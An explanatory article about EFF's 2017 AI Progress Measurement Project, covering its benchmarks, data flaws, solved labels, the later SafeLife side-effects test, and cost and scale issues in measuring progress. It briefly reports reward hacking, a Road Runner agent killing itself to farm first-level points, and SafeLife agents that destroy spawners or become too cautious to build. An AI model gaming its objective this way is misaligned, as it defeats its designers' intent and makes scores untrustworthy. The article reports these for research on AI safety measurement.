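# The EFF AI Progress Measurement Project

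## Why EFF began measuring AI progress, and how long the project ran

The EFF AI Progress Measurement Project was a public collection of results from artificial intelligence research. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, launched it on 20 June 2017, and it was active only during that year. The collection was a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines text, code, tables and graphs. It recorded how well AI systems did at tasks such as recognising images, playing games, reading and translating. Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser, both then at EFF, were its original authors, and anyone could correct the notebook or add to it.

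EFF is a San Francisco nonprofit founded in 1990. *Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation* (Eckersley, Gillula and Williams, 2017), a submission to a House of Lords committee, describes it as a group of activists, lawyers and technologists with tens of thousands of dues-paying members. Tracking machine learning papers was not an obvious project for such a group. Eckersley, its chief computer scientist, had a doctorate in computer science and law, but his best-known projects there concerned web security and privacy. According to the Partnership on AI (2018), they included Let's Encrypt, which helps websites offer encrypted connections, and Privacy Badger, a privacy tool for web users.

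### Benchmarks, the state of the art and human baselines

The notebook was built from benchmarks, which are fixed tests for comparing AI systems, usually made up of a dataset and a scoring rule. One example in the notebook, *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), is LAMBADA, in which a system reads a short passage from a story and has to guess the last word. In one passage, Julia tells a man with a cigarette in his mouth that he just has to click the shutter. He nods and takes the camera, but the system has to supply the word "camera", which appears nowhere else in the passage. The score is the share of passages for which the system guesses the right word.

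Every system faces the same passages under the same rule, so results from different laboratories can be compared. The best result published by a given date is the state of the art. Suppose a paper in March reports 50% and a paper in June reports 55%. The state of the art is then 50% until June and 55% afterwards, and a line through those best scores gives a simple picture of progress. Researchers still typically track AI progress this way, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind.

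A human baseline is the score that people get on the same benchmark, and it often serves as the target. In one of the notebook's tests, a program has to pick out the instrumental tracks in SATIN, a music database. Eckersley and Nasser put human performance at 99%, since a few tracks can confuse a listener. Accuracy can be misleading on this test because only 11% of the tracks are instrumentals. A program that called every track a song would be right 89% of the time without finding a single instrumental.

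Some baselines are much less firm than that. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured how well people predict the next piece of a text and got a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, where fewer bits mean better prediction. Later estimates are around 1.3, or much higher for some texts. Whether a machine has "matched humans" at this task therefore depends on which humans and which text. Eckersley and Nasser called performance relative to people "a very arbitrary standard, but one we're familiar with".

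### The launch

Eckersley and his colleague Gennie Gebhart wrote the launch post, *Help EFF Track the Progress of AI and Machine Learning*. Davis (2017) reported their authorship two days later in *Calling All Machine Learning Researchers*. The post started from the question "what is the ratio of hype to real progress?" EFF wanted to know which problems machine learning had already solved well, which it was close to solving, and which remained exceptionally hard.

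In 2017, AI results were scattered across blog posts that gave a snapshot of the field, websites devoted to single subfields, and review articles, while others appeared only in research papers. EFF wrote that there was no good single place to look up the state of the art even on well-specified tests, and that many of the hardest problems had no good dataset or benchmark. So EFF combined the existing collections and turned to the papers for results the collections lacked.

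In the post, EFF called the project an experiment and asked machine learning researchers whether the information was useful to them and which problems, datasets and results were missing. Eckersley called it a "pilot project" in *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project*, an announcement on the technology news site Slashdot (2017). By the evening of 20 June, Slashdot readers were arguing about whether any of this was intelligence. One had apparently put progress at 0%, arguing that computers only follow rules. Someone evidently from the project replied with the data on answering questions about pictures, reading comprehension and learning Atari games from the screen alone, where the rules are either loose or hard to discover. This was an early example of how EFF intended the data to be used, as evidence in arguments about hype.

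EFF's main interest, however, was policy. It wanted to know which kinds of AI it had to start engaging with on legal, political and technical safety issues. EFF argued that badly designed or badly used systems can violate privacy, threaten safety and entrench injustice, and that journalists, policymakers and users should be able to see such problems coming.

Surveillance is one reason a civil liberties group might care what machines can do. Eckersley and colleagues reminded the Lords that watching a whole population used to take an enormous amount of labour. East Germany recruited one informant for every 6.5 citizens. Once software can analyse the data, a state no longer needs the informants, which removes a practical limit on surveillance that did not depend on law. On this reasoning, progress on image or speech recognition benchmarks also matters for privacy.

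EFF did not intend the project to forecast when artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across the board, would arrive. The README, the introductory file for the notebook's code, included that question, and Eckersley and Nasser answered: "We don't know--and this project is not meant to answer this question." They wanted to compile data for "evidence-based conversations" about the state of the art in particular areas of AI. Less than three months later, in EFF's submission to the Lords, Eckersley and colleagues stressed how uncertain any prediction about timing is, then said there was "some possibility" of drastically transformative AI within 10 to 30 years. The submission also included the notebook, but the estimate does not follow from it, because scores on separate tests do not show when such AI will arrive, however fast they rise.

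### Money and people

The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, funded the project. It had begun talking with Eckersley about AI two years before the launch. The first conversation, in May 2015, covered topics including government surveillance, autonomous weapons, brain emulation and the risks of artificial general intelligence, according to Open Philanthropy's *Dr. Peter Eckersley, Chief Computer Scientist, Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2015). A year later, Eckersley and Jeremy Gillula, an EFF technologist, spoke with Holden Karnofsky and Helen Toner of Open Philanthropy. By then the funder was looking for ways to support policy and strategy work on long-term AI, according to its *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley and Dr. Jeremy Gillula* (2016).

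The grant, worth $199,000, followed in November 2016, and Open Philanthropy filed it under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". According to Open Philanthropy's *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016), it was for preliminary work, led by Eckersley, on policy questions related to progress in AI. Open Philanthropy thought his background in technology policy and advocacy made him a good candidate. The stated purpose does not include a notebook or benchmarks. Eckersley and Nasser credit Open Philanthropy with supporting the project, so some of the money presumably went there, but the $199,000 should not be taken as the cost of the notebook.

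The notebook lists four contributors besides its two authors, namely Gebhart, Owain Evans, Dustin Schwenk and Yann Bayle, whose own research supplied the SATIN music test. Much of the data came from eight collections that other people had already built. The longer list of people thanked for conversations and corrections includes Dario Amodei, Toby Ord, Eric Drexler, Katja Grace and Toner. In the README, Eckersley and Nasser single out discussions with people at OpenAI, the AI laboratory, and at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied long-term risks to humanity. The project thus had ties both to digital rights and to people who worried about much more powerful AI, as the funder's category for the grant also suggests.

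### Calo's objection

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, was not convinced that policymakers needed this. "I'm not sure how useful it'll be," he told WIRED in 2017. *Do We Need a Speedometer for Artificial Intelligence?*, a notice from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, quotes the passage. Calo held that people who make decisions about AI need a high-level grasp of the technology and a strong sense of values more than they need granular measures of progress.

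The objection is consistent with Calo's own work. *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, his law review article offering a roadmap of the subject, begins its list of key questions with justice and equity, which includes unequal application and consequential decision-making. A graph of test scores does not settle these questions. If a court is considering software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, for example, the judge has to know roughly how the software reaches its estimate and what fairness to the defendant requires. A two-point gain on a benchmark does not help the judge with either.

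In Futurism's *Keeping Tabs on AI*, Eckersley said he wanted to find the policy implications of "the real version of AI", as opposed to the speculative version that gets people overexcited. He expected the uses of the data to become clear with time, and gave the dispute over automation and jobs as an example of a debate that would benefit from evidence. He thought the data already supported the conclusion that the safety and security of AI systems was "a relevant and perhaps even urgent field of research". Yoav Shoham conceived Stanford's AI Index, a broader tracker that appeared that November. He had a similar complaint about missing data, and told Stanford News (2017) that people were "flying blind" when they discussed AI.

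EFF's submission to the Lords, dated 6 September 2017, is a fair test of the two positions because EFF already had the notebook when it was advising legislators. Eckersley and colleagues cite the notebook in answer to the committee's questions about the current state of AI and its likely development. They write that the data show "rapid advances on a very wide range of problems" and that more talent, money and computing power will probably keep the trend going.

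Their most concrete advice has a different basis. They want systems that significantly affect the rights of many people to be at least open to audit, and completely transparent, with regular published audits, where governments use them. They suggest that rules requiring institutions to measure and report demographic bias may be warranted. A footnote adds that, to their knowledge, the well-demonstrated harms come from comparatively simple systems such as regression models, a standard statistical technique, rather than from complex neural networks. Tracking the best published results would not have revealed those harms, because such simple systems don't set records. EFF also urged the government to regulate by impact and field of use rather than by underlying technique, a position close to Calo's.

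Other parts of the submission do depend on how fast AI is advancing. EFF asked societies to plan for the chance of fewer well-paid jobs in the coming decades, and it cited possible AI advances as a reason to spend more on secure computing now. A government cannot judge from values alone whether such planning is premature. Calo's objection therefore seems right about existing harms but weaker about preparation for what may come. Even for that preparation, a rising score is only indirect evidence, because it does not show when an employer will buy the system or whether the system will work outside the test.

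### From pilot to archive

Eckersley and Nasser wrote in the README that they hoped the notebook would grow into "a self-sustaining community effort" backed by a coalition of organisations, rather than remain a project EFF ran alone. They explained that some datasets were missing because "There are a tiny number of us and this is a large task!" To make contributing easy, they put a link beside every table of results that opened the data in an online editor, so researchers could submit new scores without installing anything.

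The project did get some help. An early version of the README names two contributors, Gebhart and Evans. A copy of *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser) saved in 2017 still has the phrase "pilot project" but adds Bayle, and the final version adds Schwenk. The final notebook also draws on a collection of speech recognition results that was not among the early README's sources. The suggested academic citation has an access date of 9 September 2017, so somebody was probably still editing the text nearly twelve weeks after the launch. The project grew over the summer but was still far from a coalition. It had four named contributors, and one of them, Gebhart, had co-written EFF's own launch post.

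EFF later added "(Archived)" to the notebook's title and a banner saying the project "was active during 2017 and hasn't been updated since then" and that readers should not consider the page up to date. The code may have been edited slightly after 2017. In 2026, SourcePulse's *AI-metrics*, an automated listing of software projects, gave the repository's last change as "5 years ago", which would mean about 2020 or 2021. The listing does not describe the change, which could have been routine maintenance, so it is weak evidence against EFF's account that the tracking ended in 2017.

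The banner gives no reason for the stop. Eckersley's departure seems to have come too late to explain it. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and other organisations together on questions about AI, announced him as its first director of research on 10 September 2018, more than eight months after the notebook's active year had ended. He remained a fellow of EFF, and the Partnership listed measuring AI progress among his prior work. He was still interested in the subject that October, when he discussed his measurements on the Rationally Speaking podcast episode *Tough choices on privacy and artificial intelligence* (2018) and debated how far recent progress was a cause for optimism.

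## How the notebook classified problems and recorded results

Eckersley and Nasser organized the notebook into problems, metrics and measurements. A problem is an important kind of task that a system might learn, such as image classification. A metric is one way of measuring progress on a problem, usually a benchmark. A measurement is the score that one algorithm achieved on one metric on one date. Problems can have subproblems, which are simpler cases of the task or things a system must be able to do first. A copy saved in August 2017 contains 57 problems, 129 metrics and 1,636 measurements.

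### One result, from paper to graph

Take AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs have to say what objects are in a photograph. The project kept hand-entered results on computer vision in a file called vision.py, where each measurement is a short command giving the date, the score, the algorithm and the source. The AlexNet entry fits into the structure like this:

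| Level | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parent problem | Vision |
| Problem | Image classification |
| Metric | Imagenet Image Recognition, scored by error rate |
| Measurement | AlexNet / SuperVision, 0.16422, 13 October 2012 |

One command in the notebook graphs every score on a metric over time, another prints a table for each image classification metric with links to the sources, and a third prints the whole tree of problems. The last step writes all the data, including each problem's tags, subproblems, metrics and measurements, to a file in JSON, a text format that other programs can read easily. Eckersley and Nasser warned that the format might still change, but readers could download the data instead of copying 1,636 rows by hand.

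The AlexNet paper also appears in the table for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images. That entry lists the algorithm as "DCNN" and is dated 3 December 2012, about seven weeks after the ImageNet entry. Eckersley and Nasser expected one paper to produce several measurements, but only the paper's title connects these two.

### Merged collections and entry rules

Three of the eight collections that EFF merged covered AI broadly: Jack Clark and Miles Brundage's collection of progress measurements, Sarah Constantin's *Performance Trends in AI* and Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. The other five each covered a single area. Rodrigo Benenson's website "Are we there yet?" collected computer vision results, and the Swedish Computer Chess Association had a history of chess program ratings. Gabriel Synnaeve tracked speech recognition, Qi Wu and colleagues surveyed research on answering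 questions about images, and Eric Yuan compared reading comprehension datasets.

EFF imported Benenson's results with a scraper, a program that extracts data from web pages, and then edited them by hand. For Atari games, someone pasted tables from the research papers into another program that turned them into measurements. The notebook listed the automatic extraction of results from papers among the problems it tracked.

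The rules for new entries were fairly relaxed. Contributors were to prioritize results at or near the best performance at the time of publication, but Eckersley and Nasser also welcomed notable algorithms and results that gave a sense of the whole field. Contributors were to date each result by the first version of the paper that reported it. For example, if a paper reported 60% in January and a June revision reported 70%, they were to record the January score, and also the June score if it was interesting or set a new record. Entering 70% with the January date would make the improvement appear five months too early.

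Eckersley and Nasser admitted that they "didn't check this carefully" for roughly their first 100 measurements, about 6% of the August total. They asked contributors to link to the exact version of a paper once they had checked it, so others could see which entries still needed work.

The tables have other flaws. Many results for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, are dated 1 July, presumably because the importer had only the year, so their order within a year means little. The rating for Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, comes from a page on the question-and-answer site Quora. The Atari game Pitfall! appears under two spellings, so the program counts it as two metrics. The ImageNet table includes a 2015 result whose algorithm name is "withdrawn". Its error rate was lower than any before it, so a reader tracing the record has to know to skip it.

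Atari scores are also hard to compare because they depend on how a game starts. In some tests, labelled "noop" in the notebook, the system begins after a random number of moves in which it does nothing. In others, labelled "hs", it takes over from a point in a human expert's game. One algorithm scored about 4,460 points on Alien with a noop start and 1,490 with an hs start. Both scores are in the same table, so a line through the best results can reflect easier starting conditions as well as progress.

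### Tags and the "solved" label

Most of the tags describe subject matter, such as "vision", "language", "abstract-games" or "safety". Three others compare a task with what people can do:

- "agi" means that most capable humans can do the task, so an artificial general intelligence could too. In August 2017, 27 problems had this tag.
- "super" means that only the very best humans, or human organisations, can do it. Two problems had it. Eckersley and Nasser used the category for some scientific and technical tasks because few people can read research papers, let alone understand them across many fields.
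- "verysuper" means that neither humans nor their organisations can do it yet. No problem in the August copy had this tag.

Comments in the code explain some of the tags. Reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted, is not tagged "agi" because people are only partly resistant to it themselves, with addiction given as an example. Finding security bugs is tagged both "safety" and "unsafe" because it was unclear whether automating it would make things safer. Nobody seems to have checked the tags for errors. In August one problem was tagged "languge", which the program counted as a separate category.

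The tree also labels each metric "SOLVED", "not solved" or "?". Many metrics have a target score, often a human baseline, and their label appears to depend on whether any measurement has reached it. In other cases Eckersley and Nasser entered "solved" by hand. They did this for two methods of equalising a classifier's error rates across groups of people, based on their judgement that the published methods work rather than a score.

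The question mark probably means that a metric had no target. It does not mean that the notebook has no data, because CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10, has a question mark and 35 measurements. Nor does it mean that no one had decided whether the problem was solved, because the metric "Solve all other solved problems in this document, with a single system" was explicitly entered as unsolved and still has a question mark.

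Solving a metric can also be a narrow achievement. Eckersley and Nasser thought each metric should ideally specify the training data as well as the task. Facebook's bAbI test, which asks simple reasoning questions about short texts, therefore appears twice. The version with 10,000 training examples per task is solved, but the version with 1,000 is not.

Some metrics only roughly measured performance on the problem. Eckersley and Nasser noted that people ultimately have to judge whether a translation is accurate, but such judgements are expensive and hard to replicate. They instead used BLEU, which automatically scores a program's output by comparing it with professional translations. For conversation they used results from the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, but conceded that this metric was unstable because the questions change every year.

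### Problems without metrics

In the August copy, the program counted 34 of the 57 problems as having no metric, but it left out metrics recorded under a problem's subproblems. Ten of the 34 had such metrics, including "Vision", which had dozens. The other 24 had no metric at any level.

An empty entry could mean that no good test existed, which EFF had said at the launch was true of many hard problems, or that nobody had added one. Eckersley and Nasser listed such problems anyway, partly to show researchers where a new benchmark would be useful. These included learning from a single example and recognising when an answer is uncertain.

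The gap was widest in safety. Of the eleven problems tagged "safety", only the detection of pedestrians and other obstacles had any metrics. It had five, all pedestrian datasets, and apparently none had scores. A note in the code is a reminder to import the results and choose a scale, since each system trades missed pedestrians against false alarms. Some related metrics lacked the tag, such as the solved fairness metrics and a solved metric for training on private data, but the notebook had no measure of whether an AI agent would behave safely.

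The entries for reward hacking, side effects and safe exploration were all empty. Safe exploration is the problem of learning that an action is catastrophic without ever trying it. For all three problems, the notebook links to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. The paper was only a year old at the launch, so the lack of established tests is not surprising.

The notebook gives an example of reward hacking but no metric for it. Eckersley and Nasser described how a system playing the Atari game Road Runner may deliberately kill itself to stay on the first level, where it can earn more points than on the second. Elsewhere, the notebook lists Road Runner as a solved metric, but a reader could not tell from a high score whether the system had played the game as intended.

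### SafeLife, a later test for side effects

Eckersley returned to one of these gaps at the Partnership on AI. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) presented a benchmark for side effects, meaning unwanted changes that a system makes while pursuing its goal. *SafeLife 1.0* cites the notebook as a systematic survey of benchmarks, and argues that good benchmarks both measure progress and inspire it. It does not say that the notebook's empty entry was the reason for building SafeLife, but SafeLife starts from the difficulty described beside that entry in 2017, that constraints on good behaviour are often too numerous to list.

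Partnership on AI's *Introducing SafeLife* gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. Its owner does not want it to step on the cat or rob the local grocer, but nobody can write down everything it should avoid.

SafeLife turns this into a puzzle game on a grid, using the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The player, a program trained by trial and error, can move around and create or destroy cells. It gets three points for each living cell it adds in a blue target area, one for each red cell it removes, and one for reaching the exit. It gets no points for green patterns, which are often fragile and in the way. The game tests whether the program leaves them alone without being told to.

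Wainwright and Eckersley measure the damage by comparing what happens when the player acts with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Because some boards change randomly, they run both versions for another 1,000 steps and work out how often each square contains a green cell. The safety score is the smallest total penalty for turning one set of averages into the other. Moving a cell *d* squares adds tanh(*d*/5), which is about 0.2 for one square and 0.96 for ten, while adding or removing a cell adds 1. Moving a pattern slightly therefore counts much less than destroying it, and a perfectly safe player scores zero.

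Each type of task has 100 fixed test levels. Programs trained only to earn points became competent but not safe. Their side effects fell by 30–50% early in training, as they learned to focus on their goals, and then stopped falling even as their performance improved.

Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a simple remedy, penalizing the programs for every cell that differed from its starting state. This made the programs more careful on boards that did not change by themselves. Partnership on AI describes one that became too cautious to build anything and wandered around looking for a safe place. On boards with "spawners", which keep producing new cells at random, the penalty led the program to destroy the spawners to stop the board from changing, which is also a side effect.

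SafeLife came out on 4 December 2019 and a leaderboard followed in October 2020, according to Partnership on AI's *SafeLife* page. Other researchers used it in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) to test a more sophisticated remedy that Wainwright and Eckersley had suggested as promising. The paper contrasts SafeLife with an earlier set of safety tests that had only a handful of preset levels, each with one possible side effect. SafeLife is still a small artificial world, so a good score there would be weak evidence about how a robot would behave in a kitchen. But it gave researchers a number to improve, which the notebook lacked for side effects in 2017. Nobody was updating the notebook by the time SafeLife came out, so the entry stayed empty.

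### Cost and efficiency

Even for its best-documented metrics, the project tracked only how well systems did a task, and not other measures such as the speed and efficiency of training. When the README raises the question of tracking such measures, Eckersley and Nasser answer, "No, but we'd love to," and invite volunteers to organise the data. Some entry names include related details. Many chess programs are listed with their processor and memory, and one Atari entry is called "ES FF (1 hour)", but the notebook has no separate field for this information and cannot plot it.

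In *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018) plotted the notebook's MNIST scores over time. They pointed out that the graph does not show what the many attempts after 2014 contributed, since their error was higher than that of an earlier system. Some of those attempts might have needed less data or fewer other resources. They wanted researchers to account for resources such as data, computation, human effort and expert knowledge alongside performance.

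They then took all the Atari papers from EFF's notebook, added two newer ones, and compared performance with computing time. They looked for systems on the Pareto front, meaning that no other system, or mix of systems, does better without using more computation. "Best linear", a method from 2012, was still on the front, and so was ES FF. Both could have been sensible choices for somebody with little computing power, although they look like failures in the notebook's table for Alien, where they score under 1,000 points, far below the best entry.

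Adding a column would not have been enough for EFF to fix this. Of the 20 Atari entries that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues checked, 19 fully reported performance, but only three fully reported computation and none reported the hardware. The researchers had to estimate many of the computing times. The problem was not limited to Atari. *Green AI* (2019) examined papers from two major conferences and found that only 10% at one and 20% at the other argued for a new efficiency result.

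Researchers have since begun to measure cost itself. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past five years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. Under the notebook's scheme, the second result would count as a tie, though it was 725 times cheaper.

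The exact rate is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and about threefold on another. These figures are for the price of using a finished model, whereas the question in the README was about training. But even a threefold change each year is large, and a table of dates and scores would not show it.

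## What the recorded results show about the pace of progress

EFF's archived page has lost its tables of results, but a copy of Eckersley and Nasser's notebook saved in August 2017 still has them. The newest entry is dated 21 August. The copy labels 61 of its 129 metrics as solved.

A solved share of 47% sounds as if AI had done nearly half of what researchers were testing. But the notebook treats every Atari game as a separate metric, so Pong counts as much as ImageNet. The labels in the tree of problems add up like this:

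| | Solved | Not solved | "?" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 46 | 12 | 0 | 58 |
| Everything else | 15 | 15 | 41 | 71 |
| All metrics | 61 | 27 | 41 | 129 |

Atari games accounted for 46 of the 61 solved metrics. The 58 Atari entries cover 57 games because Pitfall! appears twice under different spellings, both unsolved. Outside Atari, 15 of 71 metrics (21%) were solved.

The 21% figure for solved metrics is hard to interpret because most of the other metrics had only a question mark. Of the 30 metrics with a verdict, half were labeled solved. Those 15 were five speech recognition tests, four image recognition tests, chess, Go, the easier version of bAbI and three methods for fairness or privacy. No metric for translation, conversation or writing computer programs was labeled solved.

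The notebook's totals by tag have the same flaw. Under the tag "agi", for tasks that most capable people can do, 56 of 112 metrics were solved, but only two of the 27 problems were. Most of the 56 were Atari games.

A different system could reach the target in each of the 46 solved games, so there was not necessarily one system that could play them all well. In tests with the same kind of starting position, an algorithm listed as "Prior+Duel" scored 125,117 on Star Gunner but only 48 on Venture, while "DDQN+Pop-Art" scored 589 on Star Gunner and 1,172 on Venture.

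### Six series and their scales

The dated scores are more informative than the count of solved metrics. These are the earliest and best entries for six of the main benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Scale | Earliest entry | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Error rate | 28.2% (August 2010) | 2.25% (July 2017) |
| VQA 1.0, open-ended | Accuracy | 58.2% (May 2015) | 66.5% (June 2016) |
| Computer chess | Elo rating | 1631 (December 1984) | 3393 (February 2017) |
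| SQuAD | F1 | 75.9 (November 2016) | 84.9 (August 2017) |
| English–French translation | BLEU | 37.0 (February 2014) | 41.3 (May 2017) |
| Switchboard | Word error rate | 16.1% (August 2011) | 5.5% (March 2017) |

On ImageNet, a program makes five guesses about what a photograph shows, and the error rate is the share of photographs for which all five are wrong. The largest fall in percentage points came in 2012, when AlexNet cut the error rate from 25.8% to 16.4%.

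In visual question answering (VQA), a program answers an open-ended question about a picture and gets full credit if at least three of ten people gave the same answer. The record on version 1.0 did not improve after June 2016, but the best score on version 2.0 rose from 62.3% in December 2016 to 70.3% in July 2017. Systems could sometimes get a decent score without using the picture. On a companion test with drawn scenes, a system listed as "LSTM blind", which apparently used only the question, scored 57.2%, compared with 65.0% for a version that also used the image.

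The Elo system predicts results between players using only the difference in their ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should get about 76% of the available points, with a draw counting as half a point. A rating by itself therefore doesn't measure how well someone plays.

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, tests reading comprehension. F1 measures how many words a program's answer shares with the right one, and penalises both missing and extra words. If the right answer is "Claude Shannon" and a program answers "engineer Claude Shannon", it has included both correct words but added a third, so its F1 is 80 out of 100. Its score on the stricter exact-match measure would be zero.

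BLEU counts the sequences of one to four words that a program's output shares with professional translations, and penalizes output that is too short. The first neural networks in the English–French table scored 34.8 and 36.2 in September 2014, below the record of 37 that the older phrase-based method had set in February. A neural network passed that record in October, with 37.5. A line through the best scores would leave out the two September results, although their method would soon replace the phrase-based one.

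Word error rate is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. According to *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015), the error rate on Switchboard was 43% in 1995, and Cambridge University reached 19.3% in 2000. If the results are comparable, progress was fast in the late 1990s, slow for the next decade and fast again after 2011. The notebook's Switchboard series covers only the last of these periods.

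### Checking the entries

The state of the art on SQuAD rose by 4.5 points in nine months, starting from 80.4 for an ensemble, which combines several models. The first score, 75.9, belongs to a single model that the same researchers reported on the same day, so measuring from it overstates the gain as nine points. Single models improved from 75.9 to 82.5 by March 2017, and the notebook records no higher single-model score after that.

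Two of the SQuAD entries are also suspicious. The ensembles DCN+, dated 16 August 2017, and RMR, dated 21 August, both have an F1 of 84.888 and an exact-match score of 77.678. Different systems are unlikely to match to three decimal places on both measures, so somebody probably copied one result into the wrong row. If the score belongs to either system, the F1 record was at least 84.888, but the other system's true score could be higher. The same error seems to have affected two single models, BiDAF and SEDT+BiDAF.

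The chess series combines two rating lists, which is risky because Elo ratings are relative to the other players on a list. In May 2006, Rybka 1.1 had a rating of 2995 on one list. That December, the newer Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902 on the other. The drop presumably reflects the change of list rather than a weaker program.

Mixing sources makes little difference over the long run. The Swedish list alone gives a gain of about 54 points a year from 1984 to 2016, and the combined series gives about 55. Hardware is a bigger problem, because the series measures how much chess machines improved but not how much of that came from better algorithms. The first program ran on a 4 MHz processor, and the last one on the Swedish list ran at 2.4 GHz. The top Swedish rating jumped by 303 points from 2007 to 2008, when both the program and the computer changed.

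### Had machines matched people on Switchboard?

The "solved" label on Switchboard, a benchmark of telephone conversations between strangers, depends on a disputed human baseline. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Microsoft put the human error rate at 5.9%. It had given the recordings to professional transcribers as part of their ordinary work, with a second listener correcting mistakes. The notebook lists Microsoft's system at 5.8%, just below that baseline.

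IBM then measured human error itself. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three transcribers listen to the audio three or four times and a fourth check their work. After the check, the three had error rates of 5.6%, 5.1% and 5.2%. IBM's system got 5.5%, better than only one of the three. Saon and colleagues used the best transcriber as the standard and concluded that machines had not yet reached parity with humans. Their paper is the notebook's source for the 5.5% record, yet the metric was marked as solved five months later.

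Other estimates of human error range more widely. IBM's 2015 paper puts it at about 4%. Microsoft's 2016 paper cites earlier work on a different test, in which very careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1–4.5% of words and quick ones on 9.6%. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), also from Microsoft, notes that somebody has to decide how much effort to expect of human transcribers. The "solved" label seems fair if the target is an ordinary professional transcript, but premature if it is the best that a careful person can do.

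The result was also narrow. Of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test, 36 also appear in the training data, and Saon and colleagues warned that their models were very good at memorising speech patterns. On CallHome, which consists of calls between friends and relatives, IBM's system had an error rate of 10.3%, compared with 6.8% for the best transcriber. The notebook lists the 10.3% under a metric whose name suggests Switchboard and CallHome combined, but IBM's combined error, weighted by the number of words, would be about 7.9%.

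Machines later made fewer errors than all three of IBM's transcribers on Switchboard. By 2022 the best published error rate was 4.3%, according to *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022). The researchers who reported that result acknowledged that most of the test speakers were in the training data and that they had tuned their system on the test set.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

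ImageNet has one of the cleaner series, so it is a good place to calculate a rate. The error fell from 28.191% to 2.251% in 6.89 years, which leaves 0.0799 of the original error. The average yearly factor is

0.0799^(1/6.89) ≈ 0.69,

so the error fell by about 31% a year. The pace was far from steady. The fall was 9% between the 2010 and 2011 contests, 52% between 2014 and 2015, and 16% the year after.

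The rate also depends on whether it is calculated from error or accuracy. As error fell from 28.2% to 2.25%, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 97.7%, an improvement of less than 5% a year. Both calculations are correct, but the annual rate is more than six times higher when calculated from error.

A percentage makes even less sense for Elo, because the scale has no meaningful zero. Chess ratings rose by 2.3% a year between 1984 and 2017, but adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut that rate to 1.6% without changing any prediction about games. The gain is better expressed as 55 points a year. With that advantage, a program would score about 58% against one from a year earlier.

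BLEU scores for English–French translation rose by about 1.3 points a year. This rate cannot be compared with the rise in chess Elo ratings, because the two measures have no common scale. A BLEU score of 100 is not a sensible target either, since two good translators will often choose different words. Even two error rates can be hard to compare. Switchboard error fell by about 18% a year, but some of the speech is so ambiguous that careful people disagree about what was said, which leaves less room for improvement than on a test with clear answers.

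In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026), Lizka argues that calculations with benchmark scores are meaningless unless the scores have natural units, and most do not. The notebook's data are good evidence that systems improved on particular tests, but much weaker evidence about which area of AI was improving fastest. This is a problem for the economists who later used such trends to make estimates for whole occupations.

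### Epoch AI's common scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a way to put different benchmarks on one scale. Each benchmark is informative only for a while because, as Epoch AI explains, it can't distinguish a bad model from an extremely bad one when both score 0%, or a good model from an extremely good one when both score 100%. Tracking progress for longer requires connecting easy tests to hard ones.

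The researchers assume that each model *m* has a single capability, C, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability.

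A computer then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the published scores. The data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of all possible combinations. The method can still compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark if scores from other models link their benchmarks. To fix the scale's zero and unit, the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1.

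GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65. The formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% for them on WinoGrande, a gap of ten points. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.65, it predicts 26% and 50%, so the same difference in capability produces a clearer gap of 24 points on the harder test. On the capability scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

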